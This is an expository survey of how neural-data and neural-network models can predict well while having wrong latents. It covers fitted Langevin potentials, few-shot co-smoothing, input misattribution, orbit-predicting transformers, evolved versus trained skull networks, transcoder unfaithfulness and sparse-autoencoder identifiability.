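A model can predict new data well even if some of its latents are wrong. One could object that wrong latents should eventually produce wrong predictions, so a model that keeps predicting well is probably right. Testing on held-out data does expose models that have memorised their training data. But a false feature that barely changes the predictions has little effect on accuracy, even on new data, and one that doesn't change them at all has no effect.

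Wrong latents took different forms in two studies of simulated spikes. Genkin and Engel found false features that came from noise in the training data. In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak found extra latent states that had the same outputs as real ones.

### A landscape fitted to spikes

Genkin and Engel's model has a single latent $x$, which moves like a marble on a hilly surface while random forces push it about:

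$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -D\,\frac{d\Phi}{dx} + \sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t)$$

The potential $\Phi$ gives the height of the surface at each $x$, and $D$ sets the strength of the random noise $\xi(t)$. The latent tends to roll into a valley, or well, and stay there until noise pushes it out. A neuron fires at random with an average rate $f(x)$. The model is very flexible because $\Phi$ can take any continuous shape, but a researcher can still interpret it easily. One well means activity fluctuates around a single resting state, and two wells mean it switches between two states.

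The group simulated spikes from a known potential and fitted the model by gradient descent, which changes the model's potential a little at each step to make the spikes more probable. This potential first developed the true features. As training continued, it also developed features that the known potential lacked.

The usual safeguard is to choose the training step with the best likelihood on validation data, which the model has not trained on. In these simulations, the likelihood rose quickly on both the training and the validation data and then levelled off on a long plateau. The potential kept changing shape along the plateau, yet all these models predicted new data almost equally well. Even models with false features generated spikes whose basic statistics were virtually indistinguishable from the real ones. (For the same reason, Versteeg and colleagues count the length of training among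 the settings that control a model's complexity.)

The model with the best validation score on the plateau was not reliably the right one. When Genkin and Engel repeated the simulation with new spikes from the same system, the best-scoring model sometimes had a potential close to the true one and sometimes had one with false features. The validation data also contain noise, which can by chance give a model with false features the best score.

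A rough calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose a false bump in the potential lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.001 per trial. For two models this similar, the variance of the difference in log-likelihood is about twice the mean difference, or 0.002 per trial.

| Validation trials | Expected deficit of the false model | Standard deviation of the deficit | Chance that the false model scores higher |
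|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 6.3 | under 0.1% |

Training also produces many incorrect models, which raises the chance that at least one of them predicts the unseen data better than the true model. Genkin and Engel found that this problem shrank with more data but remained substantial at amounts realistic for experiments, and that common complexity penalties did not solve it.

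They confirmed that noise was the cause by drawing new simulated spikes for every training step, which imitates having unlimited data. The fits then reliably recovered the true potential. So the potential can be identified from spikes, given the model's assumptions, but any one sample was too small.

### Comparing fits to different samples

Genkin and Engel chose models by agreement between data samples instead of by prediction, because true features should appear in every sample, while noise differs from one sample to the next. They compared fits of equal complexity rather than fits after the same number of training steps, since the same feature emerges sooner in some samples than in others. They defined complexity as the negative entropy of the latent's trajectories, which rises as the potential gains structure.

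Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, describe a version of the procedure for trials with a distinct beginning and end:

1. Split the trials into two halves, fit the model to each half separately, and keep the potential from every training step.
2. Calculate the complexity of each potential and pair up potentials of equal complexity from the two halves.
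3. Measure how differently the latent would move in the two potentials of each pair. (They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.)
4. Choose the most complex pair whose divergence stays below a fixed threshold.

In their simulations, the two halves agreed closely until the model had found the true features, after which the divergence rose sharply. The chosen potentials matched the true potential both when it was a plain slope and when it had two barriers. To measure uncertainty, they repeated the procedure on ten resampled versions of the data and plotted the range that covered most of the 20 resulting potentials.

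Genkin and Engel applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys performing a fixation task. The neurons alternated irregularly between vigorous and faint firing. Earlier researchers had fitted one model with abrupt jumps between two states and another with smooth fluctuations. Both could divide the recordings into vigorous and faint episodes, so it was unclear whether the activity had one resting state or several. When Genkin and Engel chose potentials by validation score, the potentials differed between parts of the data. The potentials they chose by agreement were consistent across parts and across electrodes, and had two wells, which suggests that the activity switches between two fairly stable states.

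The procedure requires the researcher to set a threshold and to measure how complex the fitted dynamics are. Genkin and Engel had a complexity measure for their potentials, but they called the lack of a suitable one for neural networks a significant outstanding issue. A neuroscientist who uses LFADS or a neural ODE can compare fits to two halves of the data, but has no equally principled way to decide which pairs of fits to compare.

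### Four hundred students of one teacher

Dabholkar and Barak studied false features that would persist even with unlimited data. They used hidden Markov models, in which each state sets every neuron's probability of firing and the jumps between states have fixed probabilities. The "teacher", which generated the data, had four states in a cycle and moved to the next state 97% of the time. They trained 400 "students", hidden Markov models with 4 to 15 states, on 2,000 trials of ten time steps each. A student's latents were its estimated probabilities of being in each of its states, which it inferred from 20 neurons and used to predict 50 others.

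All the students had high co-smoothing scores. Dabholkar and Barak tested how well they could decode the teacher's latents from each student's, and each student's from the teacher's. They could decode the teacher's latents about equally well from all students, and slightly better from those with higher scores. Decoding a student's latents from the teacher's worked well for some students and badly for others, with little relation to the score. A high score was therefore evidence that a student's latents contained the teacher's, but not that they contained nothing else.

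The number of states didn't distinguish the good students from the bad. One good student had ten states but spent nearly all its time in a cycle of four. A bad student had only eight, but it often began a trial outside its main cycle and sometimes left the cycle after joining it. This didn't affect its score because its extra states gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as the real ones.

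A student can produce the same outputs as its teacher and still have extra dynamics. Suppose the teacher always starts in state A and cycles through A, B, C and D without error. The student has these four states and four duplicates, A′ to D′, with the same firing probabilities. It passes through the originals once, then cycles through the duplicates for the rest of the trial. It predicts the same spikes as the teacher for any number of trials and any choice of held-out neurons. Anyone who knows the student's state can work out the teacher's by ignoring the prime. But in a trial of ten steps, the teacher is in C at steps 3 and 7, when the student is in C and C′, so someone who knows only that the teacher is in C has even odds of guessing the student's state. The student's state also records whether the first cycle is over, which the teacher's current state doesn't.

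Duplicate states are harmless if the student enters one of them at random. The spikes then carry no information about which duplicate the student is in, so its inferred probabilities are always split evenly between them, and the teacher's state predicts those probabilities perfectly.

Dabholkar and Barak found the same asymmetry in linear models with continuous latents and in neural ODEs they trained on spikes from a network with a two-bit memory. In the memory task, the bad students had activity in directions the task did not require.

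### Learning a new readout from a few trials

Making the prediction task harder in the ordinary way did not help. When Dabholkar and Barak let the students see only five neurons instead of 20, the co-smoothing scores fell but still didn't distinguish good students from bad. They proposed a different test, few-shot co-smoothing, which works as follows:

1. Train the encoder and the readout on all the training trials, as usual, and then freeze the encoder.
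2. Choose $k$ trials at random. Using only these, fit a new readout from the latents to a set of neurons.
3. On the test trials, infer the latents with the frozen encoder, predict those neurons with the new readout, and score the predictions as in ordinary co-smoothing.
4. Repeat with other random sets of $k$ trials and average the scores.

Two models with the same output get the same ordinary score but can get different few-shot scores, because few-shot scoring discards the readout that hides differences in their latents and trains a new one. If a student has duplicate states, the new readout must learn the output of each duplicate separately, from fewer examples of each.

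Dabholkar and Barak derive the size of this effect for a trial with two time steps. The true system stays in one state, and a neuron fires at each step with probability $B$. The good student has the same latents at both steps, while the bad student is in one state at the first step and in another at the second. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the numbers of trials, out of $k$, in which the neuron fires at the first and second steps. The new readouts estimate $B$ as

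$$\hat B_{\text{good}} = \frac{C_1+C_2}{2k}, \qquad \hat B_{\text{bad},1} = \frac{C_1}{k}, \quad \hat B_{\text{bad},2} = \frac{C_2}{k}$$

All three estimates are right on average, but the good student's comes from twice as many observations. Its variance is $B(1-B)/(2k)$, compared with $B(1-B)/k$ for each of the bad student's. An error of $\delta$ in the estimate lowers the expected log-likelihood of one step by about $\delta^2/\big(2B(1-B)\big)$. The average of $\delta^2$ is the variance, so $B(1-B)$ cancels. Adding up the two steps gives the expected shortfall from a perfect readout:

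$$\text{good: } 2\times\frac{1}{4k} = \frac{1}{2k}, \qquad \text{bad: } 2\times\frac{1}{2k} = \frac{1}{k}$$

With $k=6$ trials, the good student's loss is 0.083 and the bad student's is 0.167. With 2,000 trials, the losses are 0.00025 and 0.0005, a difference too small to notice. Few-shot co-smoothing therefore works best with little data.

Continuous latents behave somewhat differently. Suppose a student has 50 latents, each with a variance of 1. One equals the true latent and the other 49 are pure noise. The original readout ignores the noise. Ten trials are too few to identify the relevant latent, so a new readout trained on them spreads its weights over all 50. Dabholkar and Barak's formula for the smallest weights that fit the data gives an error of about 0.8, compared with 1 for always predicting the mean. Once there are more trials than latents, the variance of the noise latents makes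 no difference, but having more of them still makes the readout harder to learn.

The same formula shows that the score depends on the units of the latents, as State R² does. If we divide the 49 noise latents by ten, the original model's output stays the same, but the few-shot error falls from 0.8 to about 0.002. A model with many surplus latents can therefore get a good few-shot score if those latents are small.

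Among the hidden Markov students with near-perfect co-smoothing, those with better six-shot scores had fewer latent features that the teacher could not explain. The same was true of two-shot scores in the memory task. A researcher could have used these scores to choose a more faithful model without seeing the teacher.

### Comparing models of a monkey's brain

Real recordings have no teacher model to provide the true latents, so Dabholkar and Barak use cross-decoding, which compares many models of the same recording. If all the models predict well, each should contain the true latents plus some extra features. The model with the fewest extra features is the one whose latents are easiest to decode from those of all the other models.

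Suppose one model has only the true latent $z$, a second has $z$ and a false latent $a$, and a third has $z$ and a different false latent $b$. The three latents are independent and have equal variance. Either of the other two models can predict the first model's latent perfectly, but can predict only half the variance in the latents of the second or third. The average decoding errors are therefore 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the first model is correctly ranked best.

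In the simulated memory task, cross-decoding errors correlated strongly with the error in predicting each student's latents from the true ones. Cycle-consistency, which tests whether a model's predicted rates determine its latents, also correlated strongly with this error. Dabholkar and Barak then trained STNDT transformers on four sets of recordings from monkeys and kept the models whose co-smoothing scores were above 80% of the best score. On all four datasets, models with better few-shot scores also did better on cross-decoding and cycle-consistency. Ordinary co-smoothing scores had little relation to either measure.

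Two models of the motor cortex during the maze task had nearly the same co-smoothing scores, 0.341 and 0.342 bits per spike. When new readouts were trained on only 64 of the 1,721 available trials, the first model scored 0.292 and the second 0.012, barely better than predicting each neuron's average rate. The first model's latents also followed smoother paths and separated the different mazes better, and its main latent directions made it easier to tell whether a maze had barriers.

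This is good evidence that models with equal prediction scores can have very different latents, but weaker evidence that the first model is closer to the brain. Few-shot scores, cross-decoding and cycle-consistency all penalise variation that other models or the predicted rates cannot account for. Their agreement suggests they detect the same variation, but some of that variation could be real. Cross-decoding, like cycle-consistency, would penalise a model for correctly including the pendulum's velocity if the other models had left it out.

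### Choosing the number of trials

The derivation suggests using as few trials as possible, but neurons that seldom fire limit how few can be used. A neuron that fires in one trial out of ten has a 53% chance of staying silent in all of six random trials, which would leave the new readout with nothing to learn from. With 64 trials, the chance is 0.1%. In their published version, Dabholkar and Barak recommend the smallest number of trials $k$ that makes silent neurons very unlikely.

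The right number of trials, $k$, also depends on the model. For LFADS models of the maze recordings, scores with 32 trials or fewer were below zero, and 128 was the smallest number tested that gave stable positive scores. The earlier preprint chose $k$ and the strength of a penalty on large weights partly because those settings separated the available models, which risks choosing the test to suit the result. The published rule is better because it depends only on the spikes, but the scores are still sensitive to the weight penalty.

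Few-shot scores are comparable only between models with the same kind of readout. A flexible neural-network readout needs more data than a linear one, so a model such as ODIN could score worse than one with a linear readout even if ODIN's latents were more faithful. In the monkey experiments, the new readouts also predicted neurons already used to train the models. Dabholkar and Barak did this to keep their scores comparable with earlier work, but they therefore did not test the method on entirely new neurons.

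The test also cannot detect a rotation of the latents. The new readout can rotate its weights to match without making them larger, and it will learn just as quickly. A good few-shot score is evidence against surplus latents, but it doesn't show that each latent stands for a real variable.

### What more data would remove

More data would remove features that a model learned from noise, since such features make its predictions slightly worse on average. Preferring the true model with 98% confidence takes about $8/\Delta$ observations, by the same reasoning as the table above, where $\Delta$ is the expected loss per observation from the false feature. A loss of 0.001 per trial requires about 8,000 trials. The previous section's hidden latent increases the loss by 0.000005 per time bin, so detecting it from a single neuron would take 1.6 million bins, or about nine hours of recording with 20-millisecond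 bins.

For the student with duplicate states, $\Delta$ is exactly zero, so no amount of data of the same kind would be evidence against it. The same is true of rotated latents and of $w_1=z$ and $w_2=z^2$ in the one-variable example. Comparing models fitted to two halves of the data may expose some of these models, because a latent that the data do not constrain can take a different form in each fit. But two fits can agree on the same false latents. They probably would for $z$ and $z^2$, because a linear model needs both to fit the data.

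### When models agree on the wrong answer

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If most models of a recording contained the same false latent $a$, they could decode it from one another, and cross-decoding would hardly penalise it, or not penalise it at all if every model contained it. Dabholkar and Barak acknowledge that cross-decoding depends on the "jury" of models. The same problem can arise when researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice and look for features that recur.

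Their preprint contains some evidence that models of one type share features. They pooled 75 LFADS models and 40 STNDT models of the maze recordings, all with similar co-smoothing scores. Decoding errors were larger between the two types than within each type, so each type probably had features in common that the other lacked. If one type is much more numerous, its models may look better because they are compared with more models that share their features. However, models that did badly when compared with their own type also tended to do badly when compared with the other, which is encouraging.

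A false assumption can bias every fit in the same direction. Genkin, Hughes and Engel simulated a decision task in which each trial ended when the latent reached either edge of its range, which represented a choice. The true potential was a straight slope. When they fitted 200 trials without requiring the latent to end at an edge, the model learned a large barrier near one edge. This likelihood counted only paths that had not reached an edge before the trial ended. A barrier keeps the latent away from the edge, so the false potential had a higher likelihood than the true one.

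Validation and agreement between halves would probably not expose this barrier, because the same incorrect likelihood favours it in every sample. More data would make the problem worse, since the false model's expected advantage grows with the number of trials. Genkin and colleagues recovered the slope once they included how trials begin and end. They could do this because they knew how the task worked, not because the scores had revealed a problem.

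A similar problem may have affected research on real decisions. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether activity ramps up gradually before a choice or jumps suddenly, and in one analysis the two patterns appeared equally common among neurons. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, suggest that such conclusions came from an inflexible mapping between latents and firing rates. When they gave every neuron its own curve relating the latent to its firing rate, the great majority of neurons in two monkeys followed the same kind of dynamics: a slope towards the correct choice and a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. These dynamics match neither of the older theories.

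The potentials agreed closely across neurons and recording sessions, but all the fits shared the new model's assumptions, so the group also looked for evidence that did not come from fitting spikes. They trained the models without the monkeys' choices, but the latent inferred from groups of neurons still predicted those choices with a median accuracy of 90% in one monkey and 73% in the other, better than a standard decoder trained on the choices. This supports the claim that the latent tracks the decision, though a model could predict choices well and still have the wrong barrier. As a more direct test of the dynamics, the group applied the method to recordings in which other researchers had established the true dynamics by disturbing the neurons with light. The method recovered those dynamics accurately.

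## Can a model have the right latent states and the wrong rules?

A model can infer the right latent state at every moment and still have the wrong rules for how that state changes. In a brain circuit, the next state depends partly on the circuit's own dynamics and partly on inputs from the senses or other brain areas. Neuroscientists can rarely record all those inputs, so the model has to infer them too, and an error in the inferred inputs can cancel an error in the learned dynamics. A related problem is that two artificial networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

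### Internal dynamics or outside pushes

Suppose that a single latent follows

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + u_t$$

where $f$ is the circuit's own rule and $u_t$ is the input from outside. For any sequence of states and any guessed rule $\hat f$, the inputs $\hat u_t = z_{t+1} - \hat f(z_t)$ reproduce the sequence exactly. Take a latent that starts at 0, receives one push of 1, and then keeps 80% of its value at each step, so that its states are 0, 1, 0.8 and 0.64. At least three rules can explain them:

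| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Total size of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep nothing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.44 |
| Keep everything | 1 | −0.2 | −0.16 | 1.36 |

The latents are exactly right in all three cases, so State R² is 1 and the predicted firing rates are the same. But the first circuit has a memory that fades, the second has no memory, and the third has a perfect memory that something outside the circuit keeps erasing.

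Modellers usually choose between the rules by preferring small or rare inputs, which here favours the first rule. This works only if the real inputs are small or rare. If the circuit had no memory and another brain area were sending it a slowly fading signal, the second rule would be true, but modellers would still choose the first.

Versteeg and colleagues (2026) call this error dynamical misattribution. To study it, they went back to their simulated network with a three-bit memory, but this time they withheld the input pulses. They fitted LFADS models, in which one part infers the inputs and another generates the dynamics. Across these models, they varied the strength of a penalty that pulled the inferred inputs towards a distribution favouring sparse inputs. They scored each model by Input R², the share of variance in the true inputs that a linear map from the inferred inputs can predict.

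Many models with high co-smoothing and cycle-consistency scores had very inaccurate inferred inputs. In some models, these inputs looked like the pulses that actually switched a bit, and in others they looked like the stored bit and stayed high for as long as it did. Stronger penalties improved Input R² until the models began to underfit.

Models could have latent activity almost identical to the real network's whether their inferred inputs were accurate or not. But only models with accurate inputs reproduced the real network's fixed points, which were stable at the corners of a cube and unstable along its edges. A model with inaccurate inputs had no fixed points at the corners and no unstable ones anywhere, because its inferred inputs held the memory. A neuroscientist who trusted that model would have concluded that the memory was stored in another brain area.

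Giving a model the true inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. In the group's arm-steering task, even a purely linear model seemed to capture the main structure of the real latents, although it had failed on two simpler tasks. The model received detailed signals about the muscles, the hand and the target, so its latents could have taken much of their structure directly from those signals.

Input R² can be computed only when the true inputs are known. For real recordings, the toolkit has substitutes for measuring the accuracy of firing rates (co-smoothing) and for State R² (cycle-consistency), but none for Input R². Versteeg and colleagues also doubt that a penalty tuned on one dataset, such as a simulated one, would suit another with different properties. They expect that researchers will need recordings from several brain areas and experiments that disturb the neurons.

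### A transformer that predicts orbits

AI researchers similarly ask whether a network that learns to predict orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. Kepler's ellipses describe where planets go, while Newton's law explains why and also applies to other problems, such as the path of a spacecraft firing its engine.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. The training data were 10 million simulated solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, the transformer's $R^2$ was above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position, which is already a good guess one step ahead.

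To find out what the model had learned, the group tested how it generalises from a little data. Many functions fit any small dataset, so a learner's guesses about new cases reveal which functions it favours. Their method, the inductive bias probe, works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate for the true state. For an orbit, this is the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies.
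2. Create many small datasets in which the output is a simple function of that state. The group made 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
3. Train a separate copy of the model further on each dataset, and record its predictions for new orbits.
4. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions, and compare the result with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The group then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The true law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$,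 which does not depend on distance. The program found the true law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

These formulas show that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law. But they are not necessarily rules that the transformer uses, because the program returns some formula for almost any set of numbers.

The oracle also had the advantage of being given each planet's mass. The transformer could not infer the mass from the positions, because a planet's mass has no effect on its orbit in these simulations. The researchers reduced this unfairness by including two true forces from every test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where the masses can be inferred from the orbits, and again found a wrong law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

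A model that does poorly on the probe may still have learned something useful about the state. The group also trained a transformer on the moves of the board game Othello, and its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They scored how well it treated different boards differently when learning new tasks, with 1 as a perfect score. The trained model scored 0.62, worse than the 0.84 of an untrained network, partly because it tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. Yet when both networks learned to tell which player had more tiles, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

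### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the transformer's inputs were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random numbers, so at first the lists for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues used a linear map to recover each coordinate from the trained numbers, $R^2$ was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A force that depends on distance is hard to compute without accurate distances.

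They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the models would learn to cope with their own errors. This gave better predictions, but what the models represented depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
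| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A standard approximation suggests why two positions favour the force. If $r_t$ is the planet's position and $\Delta t$ the time between observations, then

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model with only two positions already has the first two terms, so what it must learn to compute is the acceleration. A model with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

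The models with longer histories also predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model that predicted best would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law. The ellipses are correct, since they follow from Newton's law, but they apply to fewer situations.

This work explains part of the earlier failure but does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. A linear map that recovers the force from a network's activity shows that the activity contains this information, but the network may not use it to make predictions. The task was also easier because every sun pulled equally strongly, whereas the sun's mass varied in Vafa and colleagues' data. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not the strength of the gravity acting on it, so a model limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits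 accurately.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The orbit models might show their differences if we tested them on enough inputs. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks small enough to test on every input. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving that pixel's colour as output, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. We can also display each neuron's activity as a picture.

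The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 random variations. Over many generations, they arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network's irregular wiring into ordinary layers without changing the computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random initial weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

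In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures show left–right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. The group calls the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be separate affect one another.

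They confirmed the difference by changing one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights changed the width of the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole picture. A smaller example shows how this can happen. The functions

$$y = a\,|x| \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = a\max(x,0) + b\max(-x,0)$$

are identical when $a=b=1$. If we raise $a$ to 1.2, the first gives 1.2 at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The second gives 1.2 on the right but still 1 on the left, because it has a separate weight for each side.

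Rotated coordinates do not seem to explain the trained network's disorder. When Kumar and colleagues transformed each layer's activity to its main directions of variation, the pictures became only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and the difference remained. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and trained networks with a more standard type of neuron were disorderly too.

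It is much less clear whether large models are like the trained skull. Kumar and colleagues point to inconsistent answers from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. GPT-4 gets such sums right, and the group acknowledges that nobody knows whether it has a single procedure for addition or just handles more cases. Mistakes are indirect evidence about a network's internal organisation, since a model with one procedure for addition might still misread some questions.

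The skull network also learned from a single picture, so a shared rule for both halves would not have improved its score. A network trained to draw thousands of faces might benefit from such a rule. The group suggests testing this but did not do so, and argues that more data may not help at the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are scarce. Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. In an earlier study they cite, networks were evolved towards a fixed target picture without people selecting images along the way, and they were more bloated than the Picbreeder originals.

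A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), proposes an extra training loss that rewards regular patterns like those in Picbreeder networks. It also mentions Cammarata's recent suggestion that neural network representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

### A substitute for a network layer

Researchers who study language models train substitutes for parts of a network and then read the substitutes as explanations, whereas Kumar and colleagues did not train the second skull network to explain the first. One such substitute is the transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using a few active latents at a time. It therefore models what the layer computes, while a sparse autoencoder models only what the activations contain.

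Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, describes a transcoder that gives the right outputs by the wrong method. The original layer takes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \max(x_i, 0) + \max(-x_i, 0)$$

The transcoder learned this method almost exactly on random inputs, most of them zero. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that responded specifically to $p$ and produced the whole output for it. The transcoder had memorised $p$, but the original layer has no such mechanism.

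The sparsity penalty favours memorising because both methods give the right output, but the correct method needs three active latents to process $p$, one for each nonzero input, while the memorised method needs only one. Olah found that the product of repetition and penalty strength controlled whether memorising latents formed.

Suppose, to simplify, that a single latent equal to $\max(x_1+x_2+x_3-2,\,0)$ produces all three outputs. At $p$ it equals 1, and the outputs are correctly $(1,1,1)$. If we lower the first input to 0.5, the original layer gives $(0.5,1,1)$, but the latent drops to 0.5 and the substitute gives $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$. The Jacobian, which lists how much each output changes per small change in each input, captures this difference. For the first three inputs and outputs at $p$,

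$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{substitute}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. This removed the memorised latent, although some of the remaining latents no longer matched single inputs exactly. The penalty may be harder to apply to real language models. A transcoder could learn latents that are barely active but have large weights, which would correct the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. And if real networks spread each feature over several neurons that also represent other features, their Jacobians contain many small effects that a good explanation should leave out. Olah asks readers to treat all of this with low confidence.

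*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar problem in transcoders whose latents can contribute to several later layers. Its toy network computes Boolean functions and reaches some answers through a chain of steps. The transcoder can replace the chain with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's behaviour. Someone who relied on the transcoder would not learn that the intermediate steps existed.

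### What interventions add

An intervention can distinguish between models that agree on all passive data. In the example with three rules, if an experimenter sets the latent to 1 and leaves the inputs at zero, the latent's next value will be 0.8 if the circuit keeps 80%, 0 if it keeps nothing, and 1 if it keeps everything. Similarly, an engine burn would distinguish Kepler's model from Newton's. No single ellipse fits positions from both before and after the burn, but two positions after it are enough to apply the law of gravity.

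Changing only the inputs is sometimes not enough to tell two systems apart. The two skull networks match at every pixel, and Olah notes that different sorting algorithms can produce the same result. To distinguish such systems, we have to change or observe something inside them, as Kumar and colleagues did with the weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes their finding as a case where two representations are equivalent on the observed data but differ under intervention. Researchers also test sparse autoencoders by editing latents and measuring the effect on the language model.

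In a brain, an intervention can change the inputs as well as the state. Suppose the circuit retains nothing from one step to the next, but another area detects the disturbance and sends back a signal of 0.8. The latent will then be 0.8 at the next step, as if the circuit had a fading memory. Ruling this out requires recording the other area or blocking its signals. A strong disturbance can also push the circuit into states it does not normally enter, where its response may reveal little about how it usually works.

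Each intervention also tests only a few states. Suppose the circuit keeps 80% of a positive value but only 50% of a negative one. A model that keeps 80% of both would pass every test with a positive push but fail any test with a negative push.

Researchers can change any weight in an artificial network, but a weight in one skull network has no counterpart in the other, so Kumar and colleagues could not check whether the same change had the same effect in both. They judged by eye whether the changes in each picture were meaningful and chose which ones to show, though they published the full set. Their test is good evidence that the networks are organised differently, but it does not measure how different they are.

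## Do sparse autoencoders that reconstruct well recover known features?

Since the true features of a real language model are unknown, researchers test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on data they make themselves. They choose a set of feature directions, add up a few at a time to imitate a network's activations, and train an SAE on the sums. Then they check whether it finds the directions they started with. SAEs found almost every feature in some of these tests, but in others they reconstructed the data well while finding almost none.

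### Why a sparse sum might find the features

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart, and only one feature is active at a time. Every activation then lies on one of three rays from the origin. An SAE with three latents that can use only one at a time can reconstruct every activation only if its latents point along those rays. If it can use two at a time, it can also reconstruct every activation with all three latents rotated 60 degrees from the features. Each activation then lies midway between two latents, and adding those two in equal amounts reproduces it exactly. This solution uses two latents per activation, while the correct one needs only one.

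This is why the standard loss adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents, which are never negative, to the squared error. In the example, the penalty for an activation of length 1 is $\lambda$ with the correct latents and $2\lambda$ with the others. Without the penalty, an SAE could minimize the loss without finding any features. If it had twice as many latents as dimensions, it could copy every activation, using one latent for the positive values of each coordinate and another for the negative values.

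The penalty also distorts the latents. If a feature has strength $a$, minimising $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ gives $z = a-\lambda/2$, so even a correct latent comes out too small. Several newer designs control L0, the average number of active latents, more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, so $k$ is only the average per input. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

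### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The hope that sparsity reveals the true features has a mathematical basis. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data $y = Aa$, where the $m$ columns of $A$ are the feature directions and $a$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. They assume that different sparse codes always give different data:

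$$A a_1 = A a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; a_1 = a_2 \quad \text{for all } a_1, a_2 \text{ with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

This is injectivity again, but only for sparse latents, so $A$ can have far more columns than rows. They prove that, given enough varied data, any other dictionary of $m$ columns that reconstructs every point exactly from a latent with at most $k$ nonzero entries is the same as $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns.

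The proof is easy when $k=1$. The data include a point along each column of $A$, so the other dictionary must have a column along the same line. No two columns of $A$ are parallel, so the columns of the two dictionaries match one for one. For larger $k$, the proof first matches the subspaces that groups of $k$ columns span, and then the columns themselves.

Trained SAEs depart from these assumptions in several ways:

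- The theorem requires exact reconstruction. The fully trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to two language models explained 81% to 89% of the variance.
- The researcher must know the number of features and the largest number active at once.
- The theorem allows any sparse code, however hard it is to compute. An SAE's encoder has to produce the code in one step, by multiplying by a matrix and applying a threshold.
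- The data must cover the possible combinations of $k$ features. One version of the theorem uses $k+1$ random examples of each combination, which for 20 active features out of 3,200 is about $10^{53}$ examples. Far fewer may be enough, but in real text some combinations never occur.
- The theorem doesn't say whether gradient descent will find the unique dictionary.

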